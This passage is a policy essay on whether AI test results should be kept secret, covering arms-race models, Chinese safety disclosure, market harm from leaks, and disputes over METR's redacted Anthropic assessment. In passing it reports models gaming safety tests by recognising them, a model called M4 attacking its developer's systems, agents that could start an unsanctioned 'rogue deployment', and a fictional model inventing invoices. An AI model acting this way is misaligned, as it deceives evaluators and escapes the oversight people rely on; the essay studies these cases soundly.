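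The assumption about luck causes this difference. Without luck, the smallest cut in safety can decide a close race, so both sides keep cutting. As luck becomes more important, such a cut improves the chance of winning only slightly, so states that know they are close quickly raise their safety levels. States that don't know their rival's capability adjust more slowly because they did not expect the race to be so close.

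It isn't obvious how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive (a high *m*) when the technology builds on an existing one and researchers know how to turn resources into progress. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, since computing power explains most of the difference in performance between frontier models. But a small lead in one release can vanish with the next, which suggests a low *m*, at least until some advance gives its owner a lasting advantage.

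Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, because both sides run dangerous tests. This makes a race riskier under all three information conditions, since a state that takes more care bears all of the resulting delay but gets only part of the benefit. AI resembles this version more closely, because a company in second place can still cause an accident.

### The case for openness between rivals

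A state that overestimates its rival may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the dangerous missile race of the 1950s, which is their main example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had four.

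But the United States built most of these missiles after learning that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Accurate information may calm a fear without removing other reasons to race, such as a wish to stay ahead.

Fear can also come from misreading a rival's intentions. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one side sees as sensible hedging can look like aggression to the other. A leaked report that an American model is good at hacking might look like preparation for an attack, even if the testers meant to help network defenders. The leak would come without an official explanation that could correct that impression.

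Rivals also share an interest in hearing about dangers that neither can control. If one developer finds that its model can escape from a standard test environment, other developers should want to check theirs. MiniMax strengthened its defences after M4 attacked its systems, and its public account gives competitors a reason to do the same. The company could give this warning without publishing the exact steps M4 used.

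Openness may also make agreements possible. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can hold without outside enforcement if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. Each side would need reliable information about the other to know whether such a deal could work.

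The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest large example. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that countries such as Argentina and Brazil are technically able to build nuclear weapons but choose not to race, because everyone can see how far behind they would start. The treaty also offers peaceful nuclear technology and raises the prospect of international retaliation, so knowledge of the gap only partly explains their restraint.

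Disclosure works only if rivals believe what they are told. Khrushchev's boast was also a disclosure, and it made matters worse. AI test results are harder to trust because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising such tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. A state would therefore have reason to doubt a rival's report that its model had behaved safely. It could be more confident in a report that a model had completed a difficult hacking task, because a model can't complete such a task just by behaving better during the test.

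### What Chinese developers disclose

The case for openness is weaker if only one side is open. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found published model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine of those results were available at or before launch, and 813 models had no safety disclosure that it could find.

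These figures cover only what the companies published, and the companies may have run tests in private. The figures also give a minor release from 2021 the same weight as a frontier model from 2026. Some testing also happens outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that a Chinese research institute launched in April 2024 and that an industry alliance helped bring companies into. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risk. The index's reviewers also praised safety practices that Chinese law requires, such as incident reporting.

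DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company will test every model it plans to release with open weights for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will test the models without the safeguards of its online service, because those safeguards do not come with the weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each danger. The lowest tier is for models weaker than the best open-weight model, and the highest is for those that match or exceed the frontier. Models above the lowest tier need approval from an internal ethics committee before DeepSeek can release their weights.

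This policy gives DeepSeek a safety reason to want accurate information about American models. If DeepSeek overestimated the frontier, it might put its own model in too low a tier and examine it less strictly. But the policy, as Liu describes it, requires only an internal record for models in the highest tier and does not commit DeepSeek to publishing the results.

British and American officials who offered China test results would therefore have little reason to expect similar results in return without an agreed exchange. They can partly make up for the missing results by testing Chinese open-weight models themselves. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. China can't test an unreleased American model in this way. The American advantage may shrink, however, as Chinese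 developers withhold more from their public releases. MiniMax has restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public release and plans to provide them separately to a limited set of domestic research institutions.

### Two leaks compared

If test results for an unreleased American model leaked to China, they might show that the model completes nearly every hacking task the best Chinese model fails, or that it is only slightly better than the Chinese model.

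The race model can represent both possibilities. Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.5, and luck plays no part. The rival's capability is 0.3 if it is far behind and 1.3 if it is close. With no leak, the leader knows only its own capability and chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster.

| Rival's position | No leak | Rival secretly learns the leader's capability | Both know both capabilities |
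|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind (0.3) | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Close behind (1.3) | 25% | 45% | 80% |

The middle column goes beyond the published model, in which teams never spy on each other. The leader's score is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. A close rival that learns this score can win by cutting its own safety level from 0.65 to just under 0.55. If the leader also knows the rival's capability, it has to guard against the rival dropping all precautions and scoring 1.3, so it must cut its own safety level from 0.75 to 0.2.

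In the model, a rival that is far behind can't win whatever it does, but the leader will take full precautions only if it knows this. The leader doesn't learn this from a leak of its own information. The model's favorable result for large gaps therefore supports an exchange of information more than it supports a one-way leak.

A close race is much less dangerous when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Solving the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues for the same two rivals, with both capabilities known, gives a 58% chance of disaster in the close race at *m* = 5 and about 4% at *m* = 2, where luck matters more. With a distant rival, the chance is about 8% at *m* = 5 and 7% at *m* = 2, because the rival might win by luck after taking few precautions. The close race is therefore safer than the distant one at *m* = 2.

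Some historical evidence suggests that revealing a close race is dangerous. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried to put its own satellite in orbit, and did so four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, built its first bomb in 1979 and set off no race among its rivals. But the United States responded to Sputnik mostly with more urgency and money, whereas in the race model each side's resources are fixed and it can change only its precautions. A leak that led China to spend more on AI would narrow the lead without necessarily making anyone less careful.

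For the same reason, a rival that learns it is far behind may not give up. It could instead spend more, try harder to steal weights or attack before the leader's advantage grows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* offers some reassurance. In its model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another technology race model in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

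A leak would matter less if it only confirmed what a rival already believed. Published estimates put the American lead at several months, so a test result showing about the same gap should change few of the rival's plans. Results showing an unexpected jump or stall in capabilities would be the most likely to change them.

A leaked forecast might be more dangerous than a leaked test score. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bas and Coe's finding that a rival's estimate of when a weapons programme will be finished predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. If the same is true of AI, the part of a test report most likely to provoke a rival could be the date by which the testers expect a model to have a decisive military use.

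## Effects on competition between AI companies

The other half of the fifth premise is that a leak harms the market. This harm can occur between companies from the same country, so it doesn't depend on the fourth premise, which was about national leads. If one Californian developer gets another's test results, the American lead over China stays the same, but the developer whose results leaked may lose customers, staff or part of the return on its research.

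### How a competitor could use unreleased results

A competitor's quickest response to a leak is to change its prices. If it knows a better model is coming, it can offer discounts before its customers have a reason to leave. It can also launch its own model early if one is nearly ready, though the easiest weeks to cut from the schedule may be those set aside for safety testing.

A competitor that sees a leaked test report could copy the research direction, but that takes months, and it could have started anyway once the model came out. It may gain more by finding the people who worked on the improved ability and offering them jobs. It can also tell customers or journalists about a weakness, at the risk of revealing that it has seen the report.

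Developers were withholding information from competitors long before outside testing became common. Bucknall and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the model's architecture in its GPT-3 paper but left such details out of its GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape".

### Five weeks before a launch

Suppose a rival called Wren gets the test report on Heron 4, a fictional AI model, five weeks before the model launches. The report shows that Heron 4 can do a company's monthly bookkeeping unaided but sometimes makes up an invoice when one is missing.

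Wren's staff spend the first week working out whether the leaked report is genuine and whether the improvement came from the model or from the testers' scaffold. In the second week, Wren offers its business customers 20% off if they sign for a year. In the third, it cuts two weeks of testing from its next model. In the fourth, a recruiter starts calling Heron's bookkeeping team. In the fifth, an unnamed source tells a journalist that Heron 4 invents invoices, and its developer spends launch week answering questions about a fault it has mostly fixed.

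The discount probably matters most. Say 60 customers each pay Wren $1 million a year for a model that is worth $1.5 million to them. For 20 of them, Heron 4 would be worth $2 million at the same price, so they would switch at launch. The other 40 have no use for its new abilities. None of the 60 knows that Heron 4 is coming, so they all accept the discount. Ignoring the cost of running the models, the first year looks like this:

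| | No leak | Leak | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren's revenue | $40m | $48m | +$8m |
| Heron's revenue from these customers | $20m | $0 | −$20m |
| Value to customers, minus what they pay | $40m | $42m | +$2m |
| Total | $100m | $90m | −$10m |

Heron's developer loses $20 million, but Wren and the customers gain half of that. The market as a whole loses the other $10 million, because 20 customers spend a year with a model that suits them less well. If a newspaper had printed the results, those 20 would have known to wait, and Wren could have kept them only by cutting its price below $500,000. A secret leak to one competitor can therefore harm the market more than a public leak.

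### Harm to a company and harm to competition

A company is harmed when it loses business to a cheaper rival, but that is how competition is supposed to work. The market is harmed if customers get worse products, higher prices or less choice, or if companies stop paying for research. Some secrets also protect a company to the detriment of other people. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may hide its training data partly to defend itself against copyright claims. A leak of that data could cost the developer a great deal in court without reducing competition.

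Economists call it a knowledge spillover when one company's research benefits others that did not pay for it. Kenneth Arrow explained the problem this creates in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Letting another person use a discovery costs almost nothing, so society gets the most from it if everybody can use it at once. But then companies have little reason to pay for the research. Secrecy gives them a reason, but it also means that fewer people use the result.

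FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step in language models, shows how much competitors can gain from a spillover. It was published in 2022 with a claimed 7.6-fold speed-up, and any developer could then use it. If a company had kept it secret, its competitors would have continued paying for the slower method.

Spillovers also happen without a leak. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals typically learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found that the benefits of a company's research to others outweighed the business it took from rivals. They estimated that society's return on research was at least twice the company's own.

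That estimate can support either side of the argument about leaks. It suggests that followers create a lot of value when they catch up, as they seem to when American businesses choose cheap Chinese open-weight models. It also suggests that companies already do too little research because they keep less than half of the benefit, and that leaks would leave them with even less. Neither study covers frontier AI, where products change much faster.

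How much a leak discourages research depends on how likely it is. Suppose a company expects a project that costs $100 million to bring in $110 million, and a leak would reduce that revenue by $60 million. With a 4% chance of a leak, the average loss is $2.4 million, so the company still expects a profit of $7.6 million. It would expect to lose money only if the chance of a leak exceeded one in six. Occasional leaks should therefore stop only projects that were barely worth doing, unless each leak is very costly.

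A leak most clearly distorts competition when a single competitor gets the information. Wren gains an advantage over Heron's developer and over every other company that would have liked to make the same offer in time. Publishing the results would remove that advantage, though Heron's developer might still lose sales.

### Selling a stolen result

Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

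A stolen headline score is hard to sell because of Arrow's problem, which is that buyers cannot judge information before seeing it and need not pay for it afterwards. Once a thief tells a buyer that Heron 4 completed 38 of 40 tasks, the buyer has the score. A long file on training methods is easier to sell, because the thief can reveal the score to prove that the rest is genuine. The commercial danger from thieves is therefore greatest for process knowledge, which outside testers seldom hold. Arrow's problem does not hinder an employee who takes a score to a new job, or a competitor that does its own spying, because neither has to sell the information.

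### Share prices and inside information

Test results are also becoming valuable to people who don't build AI, because anyone with a brokerage account can now bet on how good the next Claude model will be by trading Anthropic shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, offered shares to the public on the Nasdaq exchange. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised a record $81.3 billion in November. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day at just over $97.

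Some evidence suggests that such news affects what investors will pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which was 45% higher than three months earlier but still disappointing by the company's standards. Prediction markets marked the company down by only about 4%. Mowshowitz attributes the small drop to traders already knowing that Anthropic's models had for a time been weaker than its rivals'. If so, traders follow the relative quality of models closely and would pay most for surprising information about a model they can't yet try.

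American law bans trading on nonpublic information that a reasonable investor would think important, if the trader obtained or used it by breaching a duty of trust. An evaluator's employee who signed a confidentiality agreement and then sold Anthropic shares because of a bad test result would be an obvious target for enforcement. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that federal officials, including CAISI's staff, are not exempt. A single benchmark score might be too minor to count, but it would be much harder to dismiss a result that could delay a launch or that bore on the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic listed for investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

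These rules allow outside testing. Regulation FD, the rule against selective disclosure, stops a listed company from tipping off favoured investors but lets it give results to a tester who has agreed to keep them confidential. After a leak, however, Nasdaq may expect the company to make a public announcement if rumours or unusual trading suggest that important news has got out. A developer could then have to confirm an unreleased model early, revealing it to all its competitors when only one had known about it before.

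A leak hurts a company most just before a share sale. If a bad result had cut the price of Anthropic's offering by 5%, the same number of shares would have raised about $4 billion less, money that could have bought a lot of computing power. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its own sale, probably until 2027, so OpenAI still faces this risk. But if the leaked result is accurate, it keeps investors from overpaying, so the company's loss is again larger than the loss to society as a whole.

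### When rivals know each other's plans

Leaks can lead one company to compete harder at another's expense, but they may also reduce competition if the companies all learn each other's plans.

Leaked test results can weaken competition even when companies make no deal with each other. Suppose two AI companies could each launch a new model in March if they paid for extra staff and computing power, or in June if they did not. Each plans for March because it fears the other will launch first. Then someone at an evaluator that tests both models accidentally reveals that neither company is ready. Both can now wait until June and keep their current prices until then, so customers wait three months longer for the new models.

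Competition law in the United States, the European Union and Britain can treat an exchange of plans between rivals as a form of collusion, even when the information passes through a third party such as an evaluator or an industry body. Theft is different, because the victim has not cooperated with anyone. Exchanges raise the most concern when there are few competitors and the information is recent, names individual companies and deals with future prices or launches. For many years, American guidance written for health care, but also relied on in other industries, described exchanges that the authorities would normally leave alone. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute to each figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew that guidance in 2023. An average across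 the three or four leading AI developers would not have met the five-company minimum, and each developer could subtract its own figure to estimate the others'.

Companies can also stop competing on safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over a cartel that grew out of technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on it. AI developers could start to behave similarly if they learned through a shared evaluator that none of them ran a certain expensive test, since none would then need to be the first to run it.

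In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry over time. Still, companies can warn each other about a fault without discussing prices or release dates, and such a warning gives them little help in avoiding competition.

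### Testing that depends on goodwill

Developers that fear leaks can withhold access from voluntary testers. Thurnherr adds that a government institute may not know what to ask for, so it might not notice what a company has held back.

Evaluators have become very careful in response. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on it can see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns staff that even the name of a calendar event might appear on the screen outside a meeting room. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it can access. They should also avoid public prediction markets on subjects where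 they may have inside knowledge.

Some of the rules restrict what METR's people can say about the quality of models. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks. Outside official statements, they should not say that no company has a model close to being able to do a particular task, since that could reveal what they have seen in private.

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees. But it acknowledges in its account of its funding that it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from developers. It also can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. A developer can therefore put pressure on METR by withholding credit or access.

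METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, illustrates the effect. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

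The companies could not veto METR's report. They could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information, and they could redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced these choices.

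This makes the results less useful to anyone who has to choose between companies. Customers can't tell which developer is safest, investors can't tell which carries the most risk, and governments can't tell which to inspect first. It matters much less to a legislator deciding whether the whole industry needs rules. Readers also can't know whether another company began the exercise and left. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the industry would look safer than it is.

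Fear of leaks explains only part of this. An official comparison that made a company look bad would hurt it as much as a leaked one, so the company would have reason to object even if METR's security were perfect. METR had also intended from the start to assess the whole industry. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed combining assessments of individual companies into public, industry-wide ones.

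Stelling and colleagues used published documents and needed nobody's permission, so they could score all 12 companies by name, from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. They argue that comparisons put pressure on a company's reputation and show what is feasible, since a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%. But they graded companies' written promises, whereas METR examined the models themselves. At present, outsiders tend to get either a named comparison based on public promises or a deeper investigation that avoids comparing companies.

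A legal duty to undergo audits would reduce this dependence. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers covered by the law won't be able to refuse an audit, but they will still choose the auditor and may avoid those with a reputation for harsh reports or loose security.

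## What is lost when results are kept secret

The sixth premise of the leak argument is that the harm from sharing information outweighs the gain. Publishing a result increases both compared with sharing it confidentially. If an institute gives a result to one more tester, there is a small chance that a rival will see it, and publication makes that certain. But publication also reaches people whom a confidential arrangement would leave out, such as customers, network defenders, legislators and scientists with no ties to the developer. In 2026 both the US government and Anthropic withheld a great deal from these groups, and Anthropic's reasons are easier to defend than the government's.

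### CAISI and the undisclosed framework

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributed the news to the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter. CAISI and AISI still published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the order either took time to come into force or had exceptions. An exception for Chinese models would fit a policy of protecting the American lead, since such reports reveal little about American models. It would also give the public official accounts of the weaknesses of Chinese models but not of American ones.

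An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The government did not publish the framework, even though it had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models and OpenAI had limited the release of another at its request.

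The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued. In September it received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but they revealed almost nothing about what the two men discussed. The group and the government reached an agreement that month. But by early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had written to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

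The administration has presented its testing policy as a matter of national security, and officials could make a reasonable case for secrecy on that ground. From a list of the capabilities that delay a model's release, a rival state could learn which ones Washington considers most useful in a conflict. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, which is why AISI keeps its detailed methods confidential.

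Those reasons apply to test questions and some scores, but much less to the rules, such as who decides whether a model may go on sale, how long the decision takes and what a developer can do if it disagrees. DeepSeek published a summary of its own release rules in December without publishing its test questions, and Washington could presumably do the same.

Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the case, told Marcus that leaving the criteria to a few powerful people was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and would lead to avoidable mistakes. Such secrecy can also distort competition, the same harm that people fear from leaks. A large developer that negotiates with the White House learns what officials want, while a small one may find out only when officials object to a model it has already paid to train.

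The independence of the testers is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that officials at CAISI, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request does not show that anyone changed a test result for political reasons. But outsiders would have the best chance of noticing such a change if CAISI still published its scores, because they could compare them with their own.

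### A study that rivals had little reason to want

American officials had withheld test results before CAISI received any instruction. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, took part in a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. A few dozen researchers attacked AI systems to find out how they fail, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. Will Knight of WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the study.

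Fear of rivals probably does not explain why NIST withheld the study. The tested systems included Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could already download, so a foreign laboratory could have run the same attacks itself. Knight's anonymous sources said the study was one of several AI documents that NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

The researchers used NIST's own framework for managing AI risks to plan their attacks, and found some of its categories too vague to apply. This was probably the study's most useful finding. Companies that later followed the framework did not have that warning. NIST could have removed any dangerous attacks from the report and still published the criticism.

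The account relies on unnamed sources, and an agency may have several reasons for delaying a paper. It still matters for the sixth premise, because if officials can withhold a study of publicly available systems, a decision to withhold something is poor evidence that publishing it would have helped an adversary.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's case is harder to judge, because the company let outsiders see far more than it had to and then kept much of it from the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.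 Anthropic let them use its models for free, which they did mostly to analyse the data.

Anthropic also showed METR the scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use those models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the models itself. It was studying records and accounts from staff, so its work was closer to an audit than a model test.

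The findings appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

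The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

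Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos. Internal scores from unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. They also helped raise the estimate to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

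Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material was important. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it was confidential and could help competitors move faster.

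METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It could discuss the index and its overall estimates, but not several key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training techniques had become), or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore follow the calculation that produced 1.9, but cannot see much of the other evidence that persuaded METR to settle on about two.

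### The case for Anthropic's redactions

The best defence of the redactions is that they cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. These are close to process knowledge, the one kind of information testers might hold for which the leak argument is strong. A rival that knew where Anthropic was and was not stuck could reassign its researchers accordingly. Releasing a model would not reveal these facts, so a leak of them could still be valuable after the release.

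If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which is the problem METR was investigating, publishing a detailed account of how would also help other developers speed up. People who fear that AI development is moving too fast therefore have more reason than most to keep such an account private.

Without redactions, there might have been no assessment at all. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. No law required Anthropic to give METR access, and a company that expected its secrets to get out would be less likely to give access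 again.

This defence would justify almost any redaction, because nearly every informative fact about how fast a leading company is progressing, and why, would interest its competitors. It does little to distinguish facts that would save a rival months of work from facts that would merely interest it, and Anthropic alone decided which facts belonged in each group.

Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that the redactions make the public rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Ambiguous evidence benefits most from more readers, since someone else might interpret it differently. But the ambiguity also means that publishing everything would not have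 settled the question.

### A British committee asks for the full report

The dispute reached Parliament within weeks. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of the assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster (White, 2026). Anthropic called METR's findings serious and broadly agreed with them. It also conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, a trade-off it said it was still assessing.

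Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public but argued that a parliamentary committee could still see it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is much easier to justify than publication. If the committee had a 2% chance of leaking the report, the figure used earlier for illustration, the expected harm would be a fiftieth of the harm from publishing it, and the benefit to Parliament would only need to exceed that. Anthropic could reply that 2% is too low for a group of politicians and their staff, and that if it agreed to one committee's request, it would struggle to refuse legislatures elsewhere. But both replies concern the chance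 of a leak, the first premise of the leak argument, and White's letter includes neither.

### What AISI publishes instead

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that a tester can publish useful findings while revealing very little by pooling results from many models. For example, it reports how much a better scaffold improves performance, but a rival could not build the scaffold from that figure.

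Pooling results also makes it easier for companies to cooperate, because none of them has to worry that an official report will compare it unfavourably with a competitor. That matters to an institute with no power to demand access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) illustrates how easily a developer can decline.

One drawback of withholding model names is that it hides information some readers need. AISI found that one model was far harder to jailbreak than another, which shows that stronger safeguards are possible, but a customer who wants the better-protected model cannot tell from the report which one it is.

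Pooling also works only when enough companies take part. If only two companies had AI that greatly accelerated their research, each could work out the other's figure from its own and the published average. And an average across developers could not have answered METR's question, which was about Anthropic. Pooling is therefore better for showing a general trend than for warning about one company, though the warning may be more urgent.

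### Who uses the results

Business customers need results that name the model. Suppose a hospital is choosing between the fictional Heron 3 and a competitor to summarise patients' records. It can judge the quality of the summaries fairly well by trying both models on its own documents. But it probably cannot afford experts to test how easily an outsider could trick each model into revealing the records. Without an independent result, the hospital has to trust the sellers' claims, and a seller that spent heavily on safeguards has difficulty proving that its model is worth a higher price.

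Network defenders need to know which attacks are becoming easier, and when. In ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one defender examined what a 186-page risk report implied about cybersecurity, and posted the analysis the day after the report was published. If such results circulate only in private, a bank with good contacts may still get a briefing, but a small water company will probably not learn of the danger until someone uses the new model against it. Defenders seldom need the attack itself. If they knew that models can now find a certain type of flaw unaided, they would know what to repair first, although publishing this would also show criminals where to look.

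Legislators have to decide whether to act before they can be sure, so they need to know both what the evidence shows and how strong it is. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have supplied most of what is known about the technology's risks, while the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Under METR's range, in the two years a law might take to pass, AI at Anthropic would advance by 2.6 years' worth of progress at the old rate if the true acceleration is 1.3, four years' worth if it is two, and six if it is three. A law that would be timely in the first case might be badly out of date in the third.

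The redacted evidence might not narrow that range, since METR saw it and was still this uncertain, but it would let a committee's advisers judge whether the range was fair. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, ordering it to hand over what it knows.

Other scientists need the evidence most, because they are the ones who could find mistakes in it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the data behind their conclusions as they can. Cotra works at METR, though the essay gives a personal view and predates the Anthropic assessment. With that data, outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator had not lied, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Outsiders also have less to gain from faster progress than a developer's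 employees do, so they might weigh speed against safety differently.

Cotra's list also includes competitors, which complicates the argument about leaks. Law and custom make it hard for companies to exchange detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Researchers at AI companies already read competitors' reports to see how they monitor their models, but usually find too little detail to copy the method. A rival that learns from a published result about safety may become safer, which benefits everyone else.

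Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was careful or just friendly to the company. A developer could then choose whichever evaluator was easiest to please. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and admits that METR does not publish everything. In a report on a security incident, for example, METR described its method but did not share its prompts or code.

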